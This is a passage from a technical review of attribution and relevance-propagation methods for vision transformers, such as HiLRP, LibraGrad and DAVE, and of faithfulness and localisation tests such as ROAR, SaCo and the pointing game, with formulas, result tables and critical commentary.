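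In one *HiLRP* ablation, the Taylor rule retained 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 when the attention weights were held constant. Yet the Taylor rule located objects better on ViT-B, and it did better in Mehri and colleagues' removal test, scoring 38.5 against 33.3 for CP-LRP. The rule that conserved less relevance gave the more useful ranking, so neither property is a reliable measure of the other.

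### Relevance for position

The token z that enters the first layer of a vision transformer is the sum of patch content E and a position vector P, so both parts contributed to everything computed from z. Earlier relevance methods assign relevance to the patch content alone. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, prove that ignoring the position's share breaks conservation, and compute this share with the usual proportional rule, applied to each component:

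R(P) = (P / (E + P)) R(z)

If the content is 3, the position is 1 and their sum has relevance 2, the content receives 1.5 of that relevance and the position 0.5. Some transformers instead encode position by rotating the queries and keys in every layer, and for these the method collects the rotations' relevance layer by layer. It uses AttnLRP's rules everywhere else, and in total it needs about as much computation as one backward pass.

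Bakish and colleagues ran Chefer's perturbation tests on DeiT, a family of vision transformers. On the base model, negative perturbation (higher is better) improved from 52.2 with AttnLRP to 55.0, positive perturbation (lower is better) improved from 10.8 to 9.9, and agreement with object outlines rose from 50.1 to 51.4. On the smallest model, positive perturbation worsened from 2.8 to 3.6.

The maps of positional relevance also covered objects more fully than AttnLRP's, which concentrated on scattered patches. This fuller coverage is hard to interpret, because each patch's position vector is the same in every photograph and contains no pixel data. A patch can therefore become bright because its location matters to the classifier, whatever the patch shows. The final map also keeps only positive scores, so it no longer adds up to the logit even though the propagation rules conserve relevance.

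### LibraGrad

Mehri and colleagues apply the idea of constant terms to gradients in general, so that it can improve any method that uses them. LibraGrad leaves the forward pass alone and changes the backward pass in two ways. It prunes a path by setting its gradient to zero, or it scales the paths so that a product no longer counts twice:

- In attention, the gradient passes only through the values.
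- In layer normalisation, the divisor is a constant.
- In GELU, which multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1, that factor is a constant.
- Where a network multiplies two branches that both depend linearly on the input, each branch gets half of its usual gradient.

The computation grows no faster than it does for an ordinary gradient. In the removal test on ViT-B with ImageNet, the score of Chefer's rule based on attention and its gradient rose from 58.2 to 61.6, and that of FullGrad+ rose from 44.2 to 63.1. Integrated gradients scored 35.4. FullGrad adds the contributions of the network's constant terms to gradient times input, and FullGrad+ also adds the gradient-times-input maps of all the intermediate layers.

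Mehri and colleagues say that LibraGrad improves gradient methods universally, but their results contain exceptions. On a set of medical X-rays, the score for gradient times input fell from 25.5 to 21.6.

An ablation on EVA2-S, another vision transformer, supports the argument about normalisation. FullGrad+ scored 71.7 with all corrections and 49.9 without the one for layer normalisation, close to the 48.0 of the uncorrected method. Leaving out the correction for attention lowered the score only to 65.2, and leaving out the one for activation functions made almost no difference. Leaving out the normalisation and attention corrections together gave 61.2, which is better than leaving out the normalisation correction alone. The corrections therefore interact, and adding one without another can lower the score.

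Mehri and colleagues also measured how far each method's scores were from adding up to the output. On ViT-L, the average gap was 0.0 for FullGrad with LibraGrad, 11.0 for AttnLRP and 29.5 for CP-LRP. FullGrad has an advantage here because it counts the constant terms, which otherwise absorb part of the relevance. Integrated gradients with 50 steps missed its total by 8.5, and Mehri and colleagues prove that a fixed number of steps can't avoid such errors in general.

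FullGrad has a gap of zero, but it was FullGrad+ that did so well in the removal test. FullGrad already accounts for the whole output, so FullGrad+, which adds maps from the intermediate layers, counts it several times. Correct gradients seem to have mattered more for the ranking than a correct total.

### DAVE

Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, reach similar rules by a different route. They write each layer as a transformation L(X) that depends on the input X and then acts on it, plus a constant:

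F(X) = L(X)X + B

In attention, L(X) contains the attention weights. The product rule splits the derivative into L(X), which is the transformation the layer applies, and a second term that measures how that transformation changes with X.

For a single number x, the layer F(x) = a(x)x has the derivative a(x) + a′(x)x. If a(x) = 2 + 0.01 sin(1000x), then a(x) stays between 1.99 and 2.01, so the layer roughly doubles its input. But near x = 1 the second term of the derivative swings between about −10 and 10, so it dominates the gradient even though the variation in a(x) hardly affects the output.

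DAVE drops the second part in every layer. On an ordinary vision transformer, this gives the same calculation as gradient times input with LibraGrad, with the attention weights, the divisors and the GELU factors held constant. What DAVE adds is an average over slightly altered copies of the photograph:

1. Rotate the photograph by a random angle of up to 20 degrees either way and add faint Gaussian noise.
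2. Compute the combined transformation of all layers for this copy.
3. Rotate the result back.
4. Repeat for 50 copies, average the results and multiply the average by the original photograph.

The rotation targets the grid patterns that come from cutting the image into patches. The grid stays in place when the cat rotates, so after the reverse rotation the evidence on the cat lines up across copies and the grid does not. The noise smooths out rapid fluctuations, as in SmoothGrad. With 50 copies, the method takes about 50 times as much compute as a single gradient.

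Wróbel and colleagues report results on the Grid Pointing Game, which tests whether the highest-scoring location lies on the target object. On ViT-B, DAVE scored 60.2%, AttnLRP 58.4% and Chefer's relevance-based method 55.0%. DAVE's lead over AttnLRP was larger on DeiT III, at 65.8% to 53.8%. On ViT-B, Chefer's method placed more of its map's total inside the object's box than DAVE did, 80.8% to 78.6%. DAVE preserved the class probability best when Wróbel and colleagues removed the least important pixels first.

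DAVE's scores need not add up exactly to the logit, because it averages the transformation over altered images but applies it to the original one. Multiplying by the original image can also add edges from the image itself, as it does in gradient times input.

### HiLRP and four types of operation

AttnLRP has no rules for the operations that distinguish Swin and similar networks from the original vision transformer. *HiLRP* covers them by dividing every network into four types of operation, each with a rule of its own:

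| Operation | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Projections, pooling, convolutions | Share relevance in proportion to contributions |
| Product of two computed quantities | Attention weights times values | Hold one factor constant |
| Normalisation or gate | Softmax, layer normalisation | Hold the divisor or gate constant |
| Rearrangement | Cutting into windows, shifting, joining tokens | Move relevance along with the values |

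If each step in a network conserves relevance, so does the whole sequence, so a new network needs no further proof as long as it uses only operations already shown to conserve relevance. Swin's windowed attention, for example, rearranges tokens into windows, applies ordinary attention inside each one and moves the tokens back. Between stages, Swin merges each square of four neighbouring tokens by joining their vectors and applying a linear map. Networks that pool the keys and values before attention use another linear map. EfficientViT's linear attention consists of products and a divisor.

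For linear maps, HiLRP gives positive weights extra influence, controlled by a number γ:

R_j = Σ_i a_j(w_ij + γw_ij⁺) / Σ_k a_k(w_ik + γw_ik⁺) × R_i

a_j is an input activation, and w_ij⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. A larger γ makes the map less noisy but favours evidence for the class. The default γ is 0.25. The method takes one forward and one backward pass.

### Relevance that vanishes without a visible sign

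*HiLRP* also tested what happens if someone applies AttnLRP to these networks anyway and falls back on ordinary gradients wherever a rule is missing. The next table shows the total relevance at the pixels divided by the logit, which should be 1. It also shows how often the highest-scoring pixel lay on the object, across 100 photographs:

| Network | AttnLRP, total | AttnLRP, on object | HiLRP, total | HiLRP, on object |
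|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

On four of the five networks, AttnLRP's relevance added up to zero, yet the highest score lay on the object in 80 to 93% of the photographs. This is possible because positive and negative scores can cancel. In the example with the vector (3, 4), the scores of 0.384 and −0.384 add up to zero, but the first is still the highest. Someone who only inspects the heatmap or checks its localisation would not notice that the scores can no longer be read as shares of the logit.

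The mistake can be as simple as a missed line of code. Some software libraries define their own variants of layer normalisation, and a rule attached to the standard version does not apply to them. HiLRP therefore stops with an error if any normalisation runs without its rule.

HiLRP's own pixel totals are well below 1, and on EfficientViT-B1 the pixels account for only 13% of the logit. The paper attributes this to the γ rule in the first convolutions and patch embeddings. It guarantees conservation only at the tokens, where conservation is exact up to rounding through the operations its proof covers. On EfficientViT-B2, the total also depends on γ and becomes far too large as γ approaches zero. A pixel's score therefore can't be read as its exact share of the prediction, even with a method designed for that purpose.

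Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, take the division into simple operations further. Their DynamicLRP attaches rules to 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, in the graph that software records for computing gradients. These rules covered 99.92% of the operations in 15 networks without network-specific code. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP was about as faithful as a specialised implementation.

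Their rule for a sum c = a + b also deals with the large opposing numbers that can arise at residual connections:

R(a) = R(c) × |a| / (|a| + |b|)

For a single component, this gives the same split as Chefer's normalisation, but it limits every component of a vector, not just the totals. The recorded graph doesn't normally store a and b for an addition, because the gradient doesn't need them. DynamicLRP postpones the split until it can recover both values from further down the graph.

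### Relevance compared with removal

You and colleagues compared relevance with leave-one-out scores, which measure how far the output falls when one feature is missing:

LOO_i = f(x) − f(x without feature i)

AttnLRP splits relevance evenly between the two factors of a product, so the result depends on the order of multiplication. For example, the function x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4 has an output of 24. If the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, x₃ receives 12 and the other two receive 6 each. If it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, x₁ receives 12 and the other two receive 6 each. The function is the same in both cases, so the rule violates implementation invariance. The leave-one-out score is 24 for every input in either order.

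To test this on images, You and colleagues built two small networks for handwritten digits, with attention but no softmax. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied their matrices in a different order. AttnLRP's maps for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients gave identical maps for both networks, but their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so implementation invariance doesn't guarantee that a map will agree with the effect of removing parts of the image.

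The rest of the study concerns text. On short film reviews classified by BERT, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP. Holding the attention weights constant helped most in the middle and later layers. On longer reviews, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error.

If the attention weights are equal and have equal relevance, the printed formula gives every softmax input exactly zero relevance. This contradicts one of their explanations, which is that when all softmax inputs are equal, the rule spreads relevance evenly over features that have no effect.

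Leave-one-out is also a debatable standard for methods that divide up a score. In the example x₁x₂x₃, the leave-one-out scores add up to 72, three times the output, so no method that conserves relevance can match them. If either of the cat's ears is enough for the label, both get a leave-one-out score near zero, because the other ear remains when one is removed. The ranking of the methods also depends on the test. When You and colleagues removed words one after another from the short reviews, AttnLRP was slightly ahead of CP-LRP, at 0.83 to 0.79. The study does not establish whether constant attention weights agree better with removal for photographs.

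### Keeping the evidence against a class

Relevance can be negative, but many methods set negative scores to zero before drawing the map. BiCAM, from Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, keeps them. For patch j in one layer, the score is

M_j = Σ_h α_hj (v_hj · ∂S_c/∂o_h)

where h runs over the heads, α_hj is the class token's attention to the patch, v_hj is the patch's value vector and o_h is the head's output for the class token. This is the attention weight times its gradient, as in Chefer's simpler rule, apart from a slight softening of the attention weights. BiCAM doesn't clip the products, and it adds the layers together instead of multiplying them. It uses only the last two thirds of the layers and needs one forward and one backward pass.

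In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" is positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" reverses the signs. A negative score means that the patch's contribution lowers the logit according to the local gradient. Su and Luo caution that this doesn't show that the logit would rise without the patch.

They tested the maps on photographs with objects of two classes by removing patches one at a time. They took the area under the curve when the least important patches went first and subtracted the area when the most important went first. Higher scores are better:

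| Images | Rollout | Chefer's relevance-based method | AGCAM | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, two classes | 0.148 | 0.403 | 0.427 | 0.463 |
| COCO, two classes | 0.181 | 0.398 | 0.414 | 0.441 |

VOC and COCO are collections of everyday scenes, and AGCAM is an earlier method that also combines attention with gradients. Rollout does badly because it gives the same map for both classes. BiCAM's lead over AGCAM is much smaller than its lead over rollout, and about 90% of it comes from removing the highest-scoring patches first. The two methods differed by only 0.003 when the lowest-scoring patches were removed first, which is where negative evidence should matter most. The test therefore supports BiCAM's choice of the most important patches more than its negative scores.

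Su and Luo chose how many layers to use based on localisation. On VOC, using all 12 layers instead of the last 8 raised the faithfulness score from 0.463 to 0.475 but lowered the overlap with object outlines from 0.370 to 0.284.

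## Measuring faithfulness and localisation

Nobody knows the correct map for a real network, so every test of faithfulness or localisation uses a substitute for it, and something other than a faithful map can also score well:

| Test | Procedure | What can pass for a good map |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, positive perturbation | Remove the highest-scoring pixels first. The output should fall quickly. | Scattered pixels whose removal ruins the whole image |
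| Insertion, negative perturbation | Remove the lowest-scoring pixels first. The output should stay high. | A smooth blob over the whole object |
| ROAR | Remove the highest-scoring pixels from every image and train a new network. Its accuracy should be low. | A solid block that has nothing to do with the network |
| Pointing game | Check whether the highest-scoring pixel lies in the object's box. | A bright spot in the centre of every image |
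| Mask share | Divide the total score inside the object's exact outline by the total for the whole image. | A cut-out of the object, whatever the classifier uses |

### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test records the probability of the target class after each removal. The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the pixels in the same order. Each test's score is the area under its curve:

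Deletion = ∫₀¹ P(c | photograph without its top fraction f) df

Insertion = ∫₀¹ P(c | only the top fraction f of the photograph) df

Suppose the probability of "tiger cat" starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 as a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the photograph disappear. The area under straight lines joining these points is 0.21. A map that produces 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 at the same steps has an area of 0.45, which is worse.

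Chefer and colleagues' positive and negative perturbation tests apply the same idea to accuracy over many images. Keeping only the top 30% of pixels is the same as removing the bottom 70%. The insertion curve is therefore the negative perturbation curve read backwards, if both tests record the same output and replace removed pixels the same way.

### Masked images are unlike training images

As Sundararajan and colleagues warned, a score may fall only because the altered image is unlike those the network was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on images altered the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore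 still contained most of the information needed to classify the images, and more than four fifths of the original network's drop in accuracy occurred because it had not been trained on such images.

In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) show how this distorts comparisons between methods. They took a photograph of a linnet, a small finch, and removed the 30% of pixels ranked highest by Chefer's relevance-based method, last-layer attention or random scores. In all three cases, ViT-B's confidence dropped by more than 0.9 and stayed low as they removed more pixels, so all three maps scored well. Across three image collections and three vision transformers, random scores beat some published methods in tests of this kind.

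Integrated gradients did best of ten methods when Wu and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels first, and worst when they removed the lowest-scoring pixels first. This is probably because its scores vary sharply from pixel to pixel, so either order removes small spots scattered across the image. Attention-based maps give neighbouring pixels similar scores, so the test removes whole areas and leaves others intact. If a paper reports only one removal order, the choice of order can therefore determine whether a method looks strong or weak.

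### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
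4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

The new network has learned what the holes look like, so low accuracy suggests that the missing pixels contained information about the class. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 methods on ImageNet, on bird photographs (Birdsnap) and on pictures of food, which took 540 altered datasets. With 90% of the pixels removed, the new networks reached these accuracies, in percent:

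| Pixels removed first | ImageNet | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 76.68 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 |
| Edges in the photograph | 65.94 | 44.33 |
| Plain gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 11.09 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 9.23 |

Removing the pixels that plain gradients or integrated gradients ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random. Hooker and colleagues conclude that these methods are no better than a random guess at finding the important pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10, where the retrained network kept its full accuracy until 70% of the pixels had been removed using the integrated gradients ranking.

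However, the result for plain gradients doesn't apply directly to saliency maps. Hooker and colleagues ranked signed values, so a pixel with a large negative gradient counted as one of the least important. Saliency maps use absolute values, which give the same ranking as squares when each score is a single number. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did slightly better than random removal. Their version of integrated gradients also used only a black baseline and 25 steps.

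Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than random removal. The last two methods in the table, which either square each noisy gradient before averaging or take the variance (VarGrad), scored best by far. Squaring alone doesn't explain their success. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both methods seemed to remove whole objects, but could not say why.

### Objections to ROAR

ROAR gives better scores to maps whose highlighted pixels form solid regions. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared removing scattered random pixels with removing a single random rectangle on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. Neither choice used any information about the network. With half of each image removed, the retrained network reached 71.0% accuracy for scattered pixels and 28.2% for the rectangle. Scattered removal leaves visible pixels throughout the image, which a network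 can use to infer what is missing, but a rectangle may cover the whole bird.

Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from several attribution methods and a few controls. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the score from ROAD, a later variant that removes pixels differently, in 78 of 81. But blurring a map without using the network can't add information about the network, by a theorem called the data processing inequality.

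They also prove that a map can lose all its information about the network and still get a better score. In their example, an image has two pixels and the label always equals the first. The original map marks the first pixel for one network and the second for another. The processed map marks the first pixel for both, so it no longer distinguishes the networks. It scores better because removing the first pixel always destroys the information about the label.

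Some improvements from blurring may be real. A blurred map contains no more information than the original, but it may rank pixels better if the blur averages out noise. The random rectangle is clearer evidence of bias because it contained no information. The same bias may explain part of the lead that VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad have, since they remove whole objects. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation*, smoothing the paper's own maps was enough to bring their ROAR results level with Grad-CAM's.

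A deeper objection is that ROAR tests a different network from the one the map explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the method with an artificial dataset of 16 features:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The label depends on the sign of z, and only the first four entries of a are non-zero, so only four of the 16 features contain information about the label. The same random disturbance η affects all 16 features, and ε adds a little independent noise. Hooker and colleagues tested the worst possible ranking by removing the 12 uninformative features first. A linear model quickly lost accuracy without retraining, but retrained models lost none until all 12 were gone. The researchers take this as evidence that retraining exposes a bad ranking.

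But the original model does use those 12 features. They contain η, so the model can use them to cancel the disturbance in the four informative ones, and its calculation fails without them. A retrained model can cancel η with the four remaining features alone. In this example, the test without retraining therefore detected real reliance that ROAR missed. ROAR measures how much information about the label a map removes from the dataset, which can differ from what the original classifier uses. If a classifier relies only on a cat's left ear, a faithful map marks that ear, but the retrained network can learn to use the right ear.

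The holes can also reveal the class. If a map marks a bird precisely, the hole is shaped like a bird, and the new network can learn to recognise that shape. An accurate map would then get a bad score.

### A coefficient for vision transformers

Wu and colleagues avoid retraining by removing less of the image at a time. They sort the pixels by score and divide them into K equal groups, usually ten. They replace each group in turn with the image's average colour, record the drop in the predicted class's probability, and restore the group before testing the next.

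Each pair of groups counts in the map's favour if the group with the higher score causes at least as large a drop. The weight of the pair is the difference between the two groups' total scores, s_i − s_j. The coefficient, called SaCo, is

SaCo = Σ_{i<j} ±(s_i − s_j) / Σ_{i<j} (s_i − s_j)

with a plus for pairs in the right order and a minus for the others. For example, suppose three groups have scores of 6, 3 and 1, and cause drops of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10. Only the last two are in the wrong order, so the coefficient is (3 + 5 − 2)/10 = 0.6. It ranges from −1 to 1, and random scores get about zero.

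The averages for three vision transformers on ImageNet were:

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer's attention-based rule | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| Chefer's relevance-based method | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| ATTCAT, another attention-based method | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
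| Grad-CAM | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |

With ten groups, multiplying last-layer attention by its gradient raised the coefficient from 0.184 to 0.378, while combining all the layers with rollout raised it only to 0.245. The low Grad-CAM score is for Chefer and colleagues' unusual adaptation of the method.

The number of groups affects the ranking of the methods. ATTCAT comes sixth of the ten with 5 groups and second with 20. The coefficient also depends on the size of the scores, not just their order. In the example with scores of 6, 3 and 1, squaring the scores would keep their order but raise the coefficient from 0.6 to 0.77 if each group were a single pixel.

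Replacing a tenth of the pixels still produces an unfamiliar image. This may put integrated gradients at a disadvantage, because each of its groups consists of pixels scattered over the photograph, and removing any group could do similar damage. SaCo reliably gives random maps a bad score, which is a clear improvement, but this doesn't show that it compares other maps fairly.

### The pointing game and exact masks

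The pointing game counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the object's box, and reports the proportion of hits. The other pixels in the map don't affect the result. Objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be large and central, so a random point is often a hit too.

*HiLRP* demonstrates the problem by using a bright spot in the centre of every image, whatever the photograph shows. This spot scored near the top in the pointing game and overlapped more with the marked objects than any real attribution method did.

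The mask share, also called the energy-based pointing game, uses the whole map and the object's exact outline:

Mask share = Σ_{p in the object} M_p / Σ_p M_p

A uniform map's mask share equals the fraction of the image that the object covers. It is much harder to get a high mask share with a central blob, but the score still measures only localisation.

### The benchmark of August 2026

Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 attribution methods on eight backbones, using 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object masks. The backbones were ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, Swin-B and five newer transformers or hybrids. Each map explained the predicted class, and the benchmark converted all scores to absolute values, so evidence against the class counted the same as evidence for it.

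A selection of the results shows how differently the same method can do on two networks. The last column, max-sensitivity, gives the largest change in the map among three slightly altered copies of the photograph, so lower is more stable:

| Method | Pointing game, ResNet-50 | Pointing game, ViT-B/16 | Mask share, ViT-B/16 | Max-sensitivity, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | – |
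| Saliency map | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 2.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | – | 1.11 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 16.41 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 1.94 |
| Rollout | – | 0.64 | – | 0.09 |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.83 | – | 0.93 |

Integrated gradients appears to localise well on ResNet-50, but on ViT-B/16 it is barely better than a random point. Rollout localises no better on ViT-B/16, although it is the most stable of the 13 methods on that network. Its maps are nearly flat, which explains both results, since a completely uniform map would be perfectly stable but contain no information about the photograph.

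The best methods look less impressive when their maps are scored against exact object masks. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 in the pointing game, but only 51% of its map's total score lay on the object. Nishankar and colleagues computed this share for six gradient and Grad-CAM methods, and none exceeded 60% on any of the eight backbones. VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of them.

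Nishankar and colleagues also ranked the methods by their pointing scores on each backbone. The correlation between two backbones' rankings averaged 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. Some of the disagreement may come from near-ties, since eight of the eleven methods scored between 0.92 and 0.98 on ResNet-50, and small chance differences can reorder scores that close. But some reversals are too large for near-ties to explain. Grad-CAM, for example, fell from 0.98 on ResNet-50 to 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, which is lower than a randomly chosen point would score, and its mask share on EfficientViT-B2 was 0.27.

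*HiLRP*, which shares four authors with the benchmark, instead attributes this failure to EfficientViT having no final spatial feature map for Grad-CAM to use. For the benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues checked the network's output and found a 7 by 7 map, the same size as Swin's. They attribute the failure to EfficientViT's linear attention, which mixes information from the whole image into every cell. Over 20 images, feature strength varied about half as much across EfficientViT's map as across Swin's. The benchmark is more credible on whether the map exists, because it rests on a direct check and Grad-CAM could hardly have produced scores for EfficientViT without one. Flatter features could plausibly explain the poor localisation, but a measurement on 20 images doesn't establish that they do.

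### Why faithfulness correlation separated the methods poorly

The benchmark's main faithfulness measure was faithfulness correlation. It replaces a random set of 224 input features, then records the change in output and the total attribution of the replaced features. After 20 repetitions, it computes the correlation between the two. If the map is faithful, replacing sets with high total attribution should cause large changes in output.

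The averages for all methods and backbones lay between −0.072 and 0.085. Nishankar and colleagues also tested whether the methods ranked consistently across the eight backbones and found no significant difference between them (p = 0.57). *HiLRP* suggests that modern vision transformers are so robust to masking that the output hardly changes. The settings probably matter too. Even if each feature is a whole pixel, 224 of them cover less than half a percent of the image, and random sets of scattered pixels are unlikely to differ much in importance.

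Twenty repetitions are also very few. The correlation between two unrelated quantities, computed from 20 pairs, has a standard deviation of 1/√19, or 0.23. The spread between images in the benchmark was 0.22 to 0.25, close to what chance would produce. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings, and more repetitions or larger sets might separate the methods better. A second measure, faithfulness estimate, showed somewhat larger differences, but Grad-CAM's score changed from 0.229 on ResNet-50 to −0.093 on MaxViT-S.

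*HiLRP* recommends measuring agreement with Shapley values instead. It divides a photograph into segments, estimates their Shapley values from 64 random orders, and compares the resulting ranking of segments with the map's. On a small Swin, the agreement was 0.53 for HiLRP, 0.52 for Grad-CAM and 0.19 for integrated gradients. On EfficientViT-B2, it was 0.42, 0.08 and 0.28 for the same three methods. This test separates the methods better, although it used only 50 images and still depends on photographs with missing parts.

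### Limits of the benchmark

The benchmark used a single random seed. Its backbones range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so it can't separate the effect of a network's design from that of its size. Some results also depend on the software. Grad-CAM's max-sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in the main results but averaged 0.27 when Nishankar and colleagues wrote their own version and ran it on 100 images. AttnLRP's pointing score on the same network is 0.83 in the benchmark and 0.78 in *HiLRP*.

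It is also doubtful that every score comes from 1,000 images. *HiLRP* reports the same pointing scores for most methods but gives the sample as 100 images. For PVT-v2, MobileViT and EfficientViT-B1, all 33 pointing scores are multiples of 0.02, which is what 50 images would produce but would be very unlikely with 1,000. The faithfulness correlations also suggest a smaller sample, because with 1,000 images chance alone would rarely move an average more than 0.015 from zero, far less than the observed range. If the sample was 50 images, a pointing score of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.04. Grad-CAM's collapse on EfficientViT is too large for sampling error of that size to explain, but many smaller differences are not.

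### Methods close to the network's own computation

Jia and colleagues used images from industrial inspection to test what they call the native-readout hypothesis, that a method is more faithful if it relies on the quantities the network uses to make its decision. They count rollout as close to a vision transformer's own computation because it reads the attention matrices directly, and Grad-CAM as more distant because it reconstructs importance from gradients.

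The study's main dataset contains 64-pixel-wide maps of silicon wafers, which show where the defective chips lie. Zero already means "no wafer here" in these maps, so filling removed pixels with zeros is more natural than in photographs. The study used RISE as a control because it uses only the network's inputs and outputs. RISE covers random parts of the image, 4,000 times in this study, and gives high scores to pixels that were visible when the class probability was high.

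The deletion scores, where lower is better, were:

| Network and its usual method | Wafers, filled with zeros | Wafers, filled by blurring | RISE on wafers, filled with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.211 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet18 with added attention, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

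The scores for the usual methods with removed pixels set to zero are averages over three training runs, and the other scores come from a single run. With zeros, attention rollout did far better than Grad-CAM, even though its classifier, ViT-Tiny, was the least accurate. On the two convolutional networks, Grad-CAM did about as well as removing pixels in random order, which scored 0.498 on ResNet18 and 0.508 on DenseNet121.

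If a comparison changes both the method and the network, either could explain the difference in scores, so it is better to keep the network the same. On ViT-Tiny, Grad-CAM scored 0.492, last-layer attention 0.367 and rollout 0.211. This is the strongest evidence for the hypothesis, because both attention-based methods beat the gradient-based one on the same network.

RISE weakens the case, because it beat all the other methods on the wafers despite being the furthest from the network's internal computation. But the deletion test gives RISE an advantage, because RISE chooses pixels by covering parts of the image and recording the class probability, which is close to what the test measures.

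The choice of fill for the removed pixels matters even more, because it can change whether the same map of the same network looks faithful. When Jia and colleagues replaced the removed pixels with a blurred version of the wafer, rollout lost its lead and ResNet18 with Grad-CAM scored best. They suggest that a small defect can remain recognisable to the network after blurring, which penalises a map that marks only the defect.

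The order also reversed on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of industrial products, some of them defective. Grad-CAM on ResNet18 had the best deletion score of the usual methods, at 0.413, and rollout on ViT-Tiny had the worst, at 0.770. RISE lost its advantage on three of the four networks, with scores of 0.709 to 0.938. These results come from one training run and 200 images, and the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so the dataset was not the only thing that changed. Jia and colleagues therefore treat faithfulness as a joint property of the network, the attribution method and the way pixels are removed.

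Attention rollout's maps on MVTec AD overlapped most with the defects that people had marked, scoring 0.244 compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for Grad-CAM on the other networks. But rollout also had the worst deletion score, so an inspector who chose it for its localisation would have picked the least faithful method by that measure.

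## Randomised models, perturbed images and impossibility theorems

Deletion tests alter the photograph and record how the output changes. Adebayo and colleagues instead replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers and checked whether the map changed. If it stays the same, it can't depend on anything the network learned.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

In the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues took a trained network and re-initialised its layers cumulatively, from the one that computes the logits down to the first. After each stage, they compared the map with the original. They used 17 stages for Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. In a variant, they re-initialised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others.

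For the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until its training accuracy exceeded 95%. This network has memorised arbitrary labels and can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. They ran this test on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, but not on ImageNet.

In the weight test on Inception v3, the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when every layer had random weights. Adebayo and colleagues report that the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. But when compared patch by patch using structural similarity (SSIM), the Grad-CAM maps stayed about as close to the originals as the guided backpropagation maps did.

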